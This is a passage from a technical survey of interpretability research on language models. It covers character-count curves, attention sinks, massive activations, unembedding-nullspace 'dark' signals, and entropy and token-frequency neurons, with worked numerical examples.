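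The sentence latents are hard to separate from the paragraph latents. Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so a latent that correlates with the distance from one usually correlates with the distance from the other. Latent 4341, for example, activates especially strongly on topic sentences, which often open paragraphs. Sun and colleagues classed latents that passed both tests as sentence latents in their overview. They suggest that the SAE itself may be mixing the two quantities. When two directions are active on most tokens, two latents that each combine them can reconstruct the stream as well as two that keep them apart, and the sparsity penalty does little to favor the separate pair. One could investigate this by comparing tokens that are equally far from the last full stop but at different distances from the start of the paragraph.

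All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether the model uses a sentence latent to predict the full stop, a researcher could set the latent to the value it usually has late in a sentence and see whether a full stop becomes more likely.

### Counting characters along a curve

The most thoroughly studied positional quantity is the number of characters in a line. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token must detect when a line is full. This is difficult because the model receives tokens as numbers that do not show how many characters each one contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using ordinary prose wrapped at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

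Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues first examined the model with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose dictionary covers several layers, and found ten latents that respond to the number of characters since the last newline. Each covers a range of counts. One seemed to fire between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count increases. The researchers compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

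For most counts, two of the ten latents are active, so on average a latent is active at about a fifth of the counts from 1 to 150. A typical latent would therefore be dense in text with long, fixed-width lines, but it may well fire much less in text without them, so its density depends heavily on which documents the researcher samples.

When Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream separately for each character count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of its variance. The decoder directions of the ten latents are spaced along this curve, and combining the two or three latents active at a given count closely reproduces the points between them. The count can also look like a single direction, because a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

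Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons why a model would represent the count along a curve. If it stored 150 counts along a straight line, it would have to place them very close together or make the vectors for high counts extremely long. A curve keeps neighboring counts apart without making the vectors much longer. It also lets an attention head compare the current count with the text's line width.

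A simplified version of the curve, a circle, shows how the comparison works. Represent a count of $i$ characters by the point $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, where $\omega$ is a small angle, and represent a line width of $k$ characters in the same way. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying the two tokens' vectors by its weight matrices and taking a dot product. If the matrices rotate the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the score is

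$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

The score is largest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, meaning $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With a one-dimensional representation, the head could only multiply the two numbers, so the score would be proportional to $ik$. It would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

Heads in the model do roughly this. Newline tokens represent the width of the line they end, and the heads attend to the previous newline when the current count comes within a certain distance of that width. With a plain circle, the score would change too little with distance. If $\omega$ is one degree and $\varepsilon$ is 5, the score is 1 with five characters remaining and still 0.91 with thirty remaining. Further bends in the curve make the comparison more precise, and several heads with different offsets together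 estimate the remaining length more accurately than one head could. For example, one of these heads alone produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tested this account with interventions. In one experiment, they removed the subspace that contains the curve from a single early layer and, for comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline, so the damage was specific to the behavior that a character count should affect.

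A second experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. The researchers used a text whose current line was 42 characters long and whose next word, "aluminum", did not fit, so the model predicted a newline. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count. Changing the stream within the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Interventions in the two-dimensional subspace that represents how many characters remain had similar results. The detailed substitutions used one prompt, so they are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its reliability, but the removal experiment covered many texts.

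The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, these heads attended to it and the model became less likely to predict the newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they then tried, most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. A few, mostly from code, disrupted it substantially, and the disruption was correlated with how much a string drew attention away from its usual target.

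These experiments provide causal evidence, which is missing for the position neurons and for Sun and colleagues' latents. However, the interventions changed the whole subspace, not one latent at a time. "Between 35 and 55 characters into the line" describes one latent's activity well, but it is the whole set of latents, or equivalently the curve, that passes the third test.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in openly available models. A linear regression on the best layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.791 in Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, the average vectors formed smooth curves, and three dimensions captured more than 90 per cent of the variance. The 20 SAE latents that varied most with the count had peaks spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149. GPT-2's $R^2$ was only 0.363, and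 even its largest version predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly. Pythia 410M, a smaller model from another family, predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone does not produce the ability.

T-Tech did not intervene on the models. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters so far in a line and the number remaining always add up to about 150. Because a regression that predicts one will also predict the other, the results cannot show which one a model represents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

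For character counts, the curve explains the model's computation better than the latents do, because it describes as one rotation what a description based on latents alone needs many separate interactions to express. But the latents were the better way to find the curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues first searched for the count without latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for combinations of quantities that the model represents separately. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve into very similar ranges, so the division is not arbitrary, although some latents split further by line width.

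It is not known whether token position works the same way in Gemma 2 2B. The ten OPT neurons resemble the ten latents in Claude, since both groups cover an ordered quantity with overlapping or shifted ranges. The dense latents of Sun and colleagues look more like single directions that rise or fall with position. A high correlation with position does not prove this, because in Claude a straight line predicted the character count almost perfectly even though the count lay on a curve. One could test this by averaging Gemma's residual stream at each position, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did for each character count, and checking whether the averages lie along one of these latents' directions or curve away from it.

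## Constant directions and attention sinks

Position changes with every token, but other broad signals in a language model stay almost the same whatever the text is. A model can depend on these signals even though they carry almost no information about the input. Setting just four numbers in the residual stream to zero can leave a large model unable to predict text, because of how attention distributes its weight.

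### Why attention needs a place to put weight

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, plus a key vector and a value vector for every token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with the key of token $i$, divided by a fixed constant, gives that token's score $s_i$. Softmax turns the scores into weights $p_i$, and the head adds up the value vectors $v_i$ in proportion to them:

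$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it cannot give every token a weight of zero. Many heads have a narrow function, such as finding the previous newline, and on most tokens they have nothing relevant to attend to. A head can then put its weight on an attention sink, which is a token whose value vector is close to zero or always the same.

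For example, suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and each value vector is a single number. The first token has a score of 5 and a value of 0.5. Ordinary tokens have a score of 0 and values that average 2. A token that matches the head's query has a score of 8 and a value of 10.

| Situation | Weight on the first token | Weight on the relevant token | Weight on all other tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
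| Sink, nothing relevant | 0.94 | none present | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Sink, one relevant token | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 9.53 |
| No sink (the first token is ordinary), nothing relevant | 0.10 | none present | 0.90 | 2.00 |

When the head has nothing to fetch, its output is close to the sink's value. If a different text changed the average value of the ordinary tokens from 2 to −2, the output would fall by 0.23 with the sink and by 4 without it. When there is something to fetch, the sink has little effect, because a token with a score of 8 gets about 20 times the weight of the sink, which has a score of 5.

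In a longer text, the first token's score must exceed the others by more to get the same weight. With 999 ordinary tokens instead of nine, a score of 5 would give the first token a weight of only 0.13, and it would need a score of about 9.7 to get back to 0.94.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, describe this as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks form. They define a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the task. They report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. One test they cite adds up the attention a token receives from the whole text and counts it as a sink if the total is, for example, 1,000 times the average. Since each token's attention weights sum to one, the average total received is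 also one. A sink in a text of 4,096 tokens would therefore have to receive about a quarter of all attention, and no token could qualify in a text of under 1,000 tokens.

According to Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks in 2023 while running models on long streams of text, with attention limited to a window of recent tokens. Performance dropped abruptly once the first tokens left the window. The example above suggests that this happened because, without the sink, heads with no relevant token to attend to spread their attention over irrelevant text.

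### Massive activations as bias terms

The first token's content differs from text to text, so a model needs some way to give it the same key and value every time. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced this to a few very large activations in the residual stream. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the largest magnitude was about 2,600 and the median about 0.2. Of the roughly 40,000 activations in the stream for a short text, at most four were massive.

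These values occur in fixed coordinates and at a few predictable tokens. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In Llama 2 13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. In Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, they also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In both Llama models, they appear abruptly, after layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and fade in the last few.

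Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model would store constants at the first token because every text has one and every later token can attend to it, and at delimiters because they have little meaning for the constant to overwrite. The first few layers may be needed to pass a token's own meaning to other tokens before the model reuses that token's vector.

To find out what the values do, the researchers changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table gives perplexity on text from Wikipedia and average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests.

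| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting an equal number of median-sized values to zero did no harm, so the collapse comes from losing these particular values. The comparison with the mean shows that only their constant part matters. The values vary little anyway; over 100 texts, the largest value in the 7B model averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the values act as biases, like the fixed term $b$ in a linear function $Wx + b$.

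The constant reaches the attention heads through normalization. Before each attention part and each MLP, Llama models divide the token's stream vector by its root mean square and rescale each coordinate by a learned factor. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 2 7B, with two entries of 2,500 and 1,500 and all the others 0.5. Its root mean square is about 46. After the division, the large entries are about 55 and 33, and the others are about 0.01. On a token without massive activations, entries of 0.5 would become 1. Normalization almost erases what the token originally meant, so the head computes nearly the same key and value from the normalized vector in every text.

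Sun, Chen and colleagues then split the output of attention at each token into two sums:

$$\sum_i p_i v_i = \sum_{i \in C} p_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i v_i$$

where $C$ contains the tokens with massive activations. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these are "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum over $C$ was nearly identical for all the tokens in the text, and it was very similar in four other texts. This sum can stay constant only while the weights on $C$ do. In the constructed example, the sink contributes 0.47 to the output of a head with nothing to fetch and 0.02 to the output of one that has found a match, so "constant" describes the usual state of a head and not every case.

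If models develop massive activations because they need such a bias, building the bias in should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 models, giving each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token. With $s'$ as the score of the query against $k'$, the output becomes

$$\frac{e^{s'}v' + \sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{e^{s'} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

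A model trained this way reached the same validation score as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the added key, even in the first layers, so the sink had moved to the new parameters. A third model, trained with an extra sink token at the start of each text, still developed massive activations.

Three other ways of adding a bias also failed to prevent them: fixing $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, giving the queries and keys an extra learned dimension, and adding a learned vector to the output of attention. These failures suggest that heads need both a place to put unused attention weight and a learned constant output, since the zero vectors provide only the first and the added output vector provides only the second. Experiments on one small architecture cannot settle this, however.

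The same pattern appears in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. Some of these models have extra "register" tokens that don't correspond to any patch. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, the accuracy of four such models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Where the values arise and whether models need them

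Later work has largely confirmed that massive activations are constant, but it has cast doubt on how much models depend on them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the interventions on a much wider range of models. Setting the activations to their mean had almost no effect in any model, but the effect of setting them to zero varied enormously. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral 7B, from 8.05 to 102 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 6.38 to only 7.09 in Gemma 2 9B, and it did not change in OPT-6.7B. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be severely affected.

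They also found that the built-in biases, the added keys and values, again reduced the massive activations in GPT-2, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, throughout training. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change did not reduce the massive activations, and the largest value was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the added key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start-of-sequence token.

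Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations emerge in one layer of each model they examined. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where normalization and the MLP together amplify the first token. From that layer on, the token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Qwen3-4B adds no start-of-sequence token, so the model must produce this direction from first tokens that differ from text to text. Attention sinks appear in layer 8.

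*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to "one or two early blocks", where a block is either the attention part or the MLP of a layer. The source is the layer 2 MLP in Llama 2 7B and the layer 4 MLP in Llama 2 13B, the same layers in which Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw these activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, two MLPs produce them, so a single source layer is common but not universal. One or more late blocks cancel the massive activations before the output by writing values of the opposite sign.

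Their account of Llama 2 7B explains how one MLP can produce such large numbers. In this type of MLP, each neuron's output is the product of two projections of the input, with an activation function applied to one of them. At the tokens in question, that function leaves its input almost unchanged. If the two projections also use nearly the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input's component along it. For a massive coordinate $k$, the MLP's output is approximately

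$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is the direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large factor. Doubling the component along $s$ quadruples the output. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in fixed ratios, and few tokens have a large enough component along $s$ to trigger them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that massive activations draw attention to their tokens. The 2026 study *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* compares the layers in which massive activations and attention sinks appear, and the order fits this claim. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

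Attention sinks can nevertheless form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization used in training, which suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. They report that suppressing either phenomenon need not make the model worse at predicting text. Owen and colleagues replaced normalization with a function that limits extreme values. The largest activation in their Llama model fell from 1,416 to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. The zeroing experiments show that a trained model may depend completely on its massive activations, but a model trained differently can work without them. Leavitt and Morcos raised the same objection to ablations of image classifiers.

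A rival explanation of why the values grow involves gradients, the signals that adjust the model's weights during training. Tokens that attend to a sink send it a share of their gradients, so a heavily attended token accumulates a large total. Normalization divides the gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a large vector keeps that total down. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the predicted relationship by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 (in relative terms) across these removals. They also cite an experiment in which weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but not sinks. On this account, the sink forms first during training and the large values protect it from large gradients.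 The values could still act as biases in the finished model.

McClendon and colleagues also found that which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three copies of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, shared none of their top three coordinates. Within each copy, the top three are set early in training, and they stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. The size of the values depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a model's weights. Quadrupling it would roughly halve the peak. Researchers can therefore describe what the values do, but the number 2,533 applies to only one model.

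Other designs remove the need for a sink by letting a head output little or nothing. Su and colleagues group them into gates that scale attention's output depending on the input, learned biases such as $k'$ and $v'$, and modified versions of softmax. One modified version adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. This is the same as fixing $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, which did not prevent massive activations in GPT-2. Massive activations may therefore remain even when a head doesn't need a sink.

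Removing sinks entirely may also do harm. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a second proposed benefit of sinks, which is that they keep tokens' vectors distinct through many layers, because heads that attend to the first token mix less information between tokens. Shi and colleagues found that weakening sinks slightly, by masking some of the coordinates that attention reads, improved results a little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 53.77 to 54.32 per cent.

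### The unembedding nullspace

A vector hundreds of times longer than usual could badly distort the prediction at its own token. Cancedda found that Llama 2 avoids this by writing the sink signal in directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output.

A singular value decomposition makes these directions precise. It writes the unembedding matrix as

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

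where the $r_i$ are perpendicular unit directions in the residual stream, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit directions in the space of logits, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. Leaving aside the final normalization, the logits for a stream vector $x$ are

$$W_U x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(r_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

so $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly the component of $x$ along $r_i$ affects the logits. If one direction has a singular value of 10 and another 0.1, a component of 100 along the second changes the logits by no more than a component of 1 along the first. The unembedding nullspace consists of the directions with the smallest singular values. In a strict nullspace these would be exactly zero. Here they are only small, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff. Cancedda takes the last 5 per cent of directions, which is 256 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 13B, and calls signals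 there "dark". (Dark signals can still change how confident a prediction is, by way of the final normalization.)

Cancedda first removed the dark part of each MLP's output in turn and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. In the 13B model, two MLPs had by far the largest effects, one of them in the fourth layer. That MLP writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the start-of-sequence token. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it and replace it with a prediction. The model's massive activations appear at the same layer and token. Since two coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length, the direction they define must have almost no effect on the unembedding's output.

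To test whether the dark directions matter chiefly because of the sink, Cancedda swapped the dark part of each token's vector with that of the token at the same position in another text. This gives every token the wrong dark signals except the start-of-sequence token, whose vector is the same in every text. The swap did not cause the sharp rise in loss that deleting the dark part of every token had caused, but deleting it from the start-of-sequence token alone did. These results show that the damage depends on the start-of-sequence token, which the full deletion could not show.

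Removing a quarter of all directions after the thirteenth layer, but keeping the dark ones so that the sink stayed intact, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. When Cancedda removed the sink signal in an early layer, the model began repeating itself, in one case writing the same year over and over. Cancedda suggests that many heads copy material from earlier tokens and copy too much when they have no sink.

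Other heavily attended tokens also have unusually strong dark signals from about the fourteenth layer on, but their vectors have almost no similarity to the start-of-sequence token's vector. These tokens may be additional sinks that use different dark directions, or they may do something else. All of the experiments used Llama 2 models that had not been trained as assistants, so other models may store the sink elsewhere.

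### How a rare value can have a broad effect

Massive activations have a very low density. In a text of 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 7B has them at two tokens, or about 0.05 per cent. Many studies exclude the start-of-sequence token and could miss them entirely. Yet they occur in every text and affect almost every later token. Describing them requires two measures besides density. Presence is the fraction of texts in which a unit is active at least once, and constancy is how little its value, or its effect on other tokens, depends on the text.

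The share of texts in which a unit fires is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts are. A unit that fired at random on one token in a thousand would fire at least once in 98 per cent of texts of 4,096 tokens, but in only 1 per cent of ten-token sentences. A massive activation at the first token appears in texts of either length.

Sun, Chen and colleagues contrast massive activations with "outlier features", another kind of large value in the residual stream. An outlier feature is a coordinate that exceeds 6 on at least 6 per cent of tokens in at least a quarter of the layers, in nearly every text. The researchers found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none was a coordinate with massive activations.

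| Unit | Density | Presence | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge latent | Very low | Low | Low, since it depends on the topic |
| Massive activation in Llama 2 7B | About 0.05% in a long text | Every text | High |
| What a sink adds to later tokens | Close to 100% | Every text | High while the head has nothing to fetch |
| Outlier feature | Above 6% | Nearly every text | Not part of the definition |
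| Constructed position unit A | 50% | Every text that fills the context | Low, since it depends on position |

Massive activations are thus rare, but they produce a dense signal. An attention sink adds a bias-like vector to later tokens, so projecting those tokens' residual streams onto that vector's direction would show a signal on nearly all of them.

A constant signal can still have a clear function, but the tests apply differently. A massive activation has a short description: it supplies a fixed key and value for attention heads with no relevant information to retrieve. This description predicts where the activation will occur and roughly how large it will be, which is all there is to predict about a constant. An intervention must then show that the model depends on the constant but not on variation in its value. Massive activations in Llama 2 meet this standard, but those in OPT-6.7B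 do not, because removing them has no measurable effect.

### Latents aligned with the decoder bias

An SAE can represent a constant with its decoder's fixed bias vector without reducing sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compared this vector with the decoder direction of every latent in their Gemma 2 2B SAEs, layer by layer, using absolute cosine similarity. Some latents are both dense and closely aligned with the bias. The researchers report this pattern in an appendix but don't explain it or give these latents a class in their taxonomy.

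These latents are more likely to record how far each token departs from the usual amount along the decoder bias direction than to act as constants. A latent with the same activation on every token would incur the sparsity penalty every time, while the bias could make the same contribution with no penalty, so SAE training should move anything constant into the bias. Suppose that the stream's projection onto the bias direction averages 10, and that the bias supplies exactly 10. A token at 12 then needs 2 more and a token at 8 needs 2 less, which takes an antipodal pair of latents. The absolute value doesn't distinguish a latent that points along the bias from one that points against it, so such pairs would be expected to produce the reported pattern. Measuring how much these latents vary when they fire would test this explanation.

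Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also speculate that some dense latents in the unembedding nullspace of Gemma 2 2B carry the attention-sink signal. They have not tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in this model only when the text began with a start-of-sequence token, which Google DeepMind left out when it trained the SAEs. The latents also come from the model's last layer, layer 25, so no later attention head could use a sink. At most, they could reconstruct something that earlier layers left on ordinary tokens. An SAE from a middle layer, trained with the start-of-sequence token included, would be a better place to look for latents that carry the signal.

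## Directions that set how confident the output is

Models such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma normalize the residual stream vector once more after the last layer, before applying the unembedding. This lets a signal that is still in the unembedding nullspace affect the prediction. The signal hardly changes the logits directly, but it counts in full towards the vector's length. A unit that writes into the nullspace can therefore make the whole prediction more or less confident without favoring any token. Every prediction has some uncertainty, so such a unit could be active on much of the text. Researchers have found both neurons and dense latents that work this way.

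### How length becomes uncertainty

Let the final stream vector be $x = a + b$, where $b$ is the part in the nullspace and $a$ is the part at right angles to it. The final normalization divides $x$ by its root mean square, which is its length divided by $\sqrt{d}$ for a stream with $d$ dimensions. Since $W_U b$ is close to zero, the logits are

$$\ell \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U\,a}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2}}$$

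The vector $b$ now appears only in the denominator. Making $b$ longer shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged and brings the probabilities closer together.

For example, suppose a model has three possible next tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 when $b$ is zero. Adding a nullspace component $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $a$ doubles the length of the stream vector, because $\sqrt{1 + 3} = 2$, which halves the logits. The table gives the result for several lengths of $b$, with entropy and loss in nats.

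| Length of $b$ relative to $a$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token is correct | Loss if the third token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1.41, 0.71, 0 | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.97 |
| $\sqrt{3}$ | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.32, 0 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 1.45 |

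Halving the logits has the same effect as setting the sampling temperature to 2. It raises the loss by 0.27 nats when the model's first choice is right and lowers it by 0.73 nats when the third token is correct. A model that is sometimes too confident can therefore lower its average loss by lengthening $b$ in those cases.

### Entropy neurons

Researchers first noticed neurons in GPT-2 that write unusually long vectors but have little effect on the logits. Katz and Belinkov speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation changed the entropy of the output more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later explained how they work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

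They began with the weights of the last MLP layer in GPT-2 small. For each neuron, they took the vector it adds to the residual stream, computed its cosine similarity with every token's unembedding vector, and measured the variance of those similarities. A low variance means the neuron moves all logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities after softmax. They looked for neurons with a low variance and a long output vector. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so one should survive training only if it is useful, and these neurons must be useful for something other than promoting particular tokens.

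To test whether their effect runs through the final normalization, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in two ways. Both fixed its activation at its average. In the first version, the model recomputed the normalization as usual, and the average absolute change in loss gave the neuron's total effect. In the second, the researchers froze the divisor at its original value, so that only the neuron's direct effect on the logits remained. The share that runs through normalization is

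$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.05 with the divisor free and by 0.01 with it frozen, 80 per cent of the effect would depend on the divisor. On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it.

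The singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero for about the last dozen of its 768 directions. All six neurons write almost exclusively into those directions, which are effectively the matrix's nullspace. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output vector in this nullspace also had the effects that depended most on normalization.

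Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in every other model they examined, but the strength of the mechanism varied. Normalization, through which these neurons set confidence, accounted for about 80 per cent of their effect on the loss in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top-ranked token, as expected from this mechanism.

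Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be one reason for the difference. Two versions of Pythia 160M differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout has lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest, so its nullspace is more pronounced. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, but this comparison concerns the nullspace, not the neurons.

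### What an entropy neuron responds to

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average. This lowered the loss slightly where the model's prediction was already correct, and raised it where the model had confidently predicted the wrong token. In one web text, the model wrongly and confidently predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's strong activation there limited the loss. The researchers call this hedging, and it matches the trade-off in the table above.

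Repeated text let the researchers predict when the neuron would fire. When a passage occurs a second time, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict that the same tokens will follow, so the model becomes very confident. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the repetition, the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first pass reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent, though the entropy was already low, so the absolute reduction may be small. On 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20 per cent.

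The neuron's activation averaged about 9 during repetition. Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, which stops it from finding the earlier passage, lowered this to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text instead left the activation at about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general sign that the text is repeating. The head's direct contribution to the neuron is weak and often negative, so later parts of the model probably relay the signal.

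Another of the six, neuron 2870, is most active on the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying is riskier than in the middle of a long repeated passage. In an example from Stolfo and colleagues, a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has another "Mr.", which might introduce somebody else.

Entropy neurons do best on the third test for a clean function, because the interventions change the model's confidence through the predicted route. They do less well on the second. The description "active when the text repeats" predicts some of neuron 2378's activity, but the "Mes" example has no obvious repetition. "Active when the model would otherwise be too confident" covers both cases, but nobody has measured how well it predicts activation on ordinary text.

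### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its output towards the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M, higher-entropy outputs tend to be closer to these frequencies. They therefore looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from the frequencies, and called them token-frequency neurons.

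Let $v$ be the vector whose entry for each token is the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average of those logarithms. Adding $c\,v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power $c$, before softmax rescales the total to one. With $c = 0.1$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 1.6. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron changes the logits directly and can change their order.

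To find these neurons, the researchers fixed each neuron in the last layer at its average and measured the change in loss, then measured it again after restoring the logits' original component along $v$. If restoring it removed most of the change, the neuron had acted mainly through token frequency. They selected five such neurons in Pythia 410M for closer study. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect of the strongest ones. In GPT-2 small, however, ablating entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more than ablating token-frequency neurons did.

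Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M shows why inspecting a neuron's output vector can be misleading. When the neuron is more active, the output moves closer to the token frequencies and becomes less confident. Its vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect from this effect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the frequencies means suppressing them.

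### Later tests of the mechanism

If entropy neurons act through normalization, they should do nothing in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). While fine-tuning GPT-2, they went through the normalization steps one at a time and replaced the divisor computed from each vector with a fixed number. They identified the same three top entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium and the altered version. Holding any one of the three at its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one.

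The explanation predicts this loss of effect, because a fixed divisor cannot respond to the length of a vector. A neuron with another strong route to the output would have kept some of its effect. Ordinary fine-tuning with normalization left in place also weakened the three neurons, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing normalization. The altered model was overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53, against 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to come from the disabled neurons alone.

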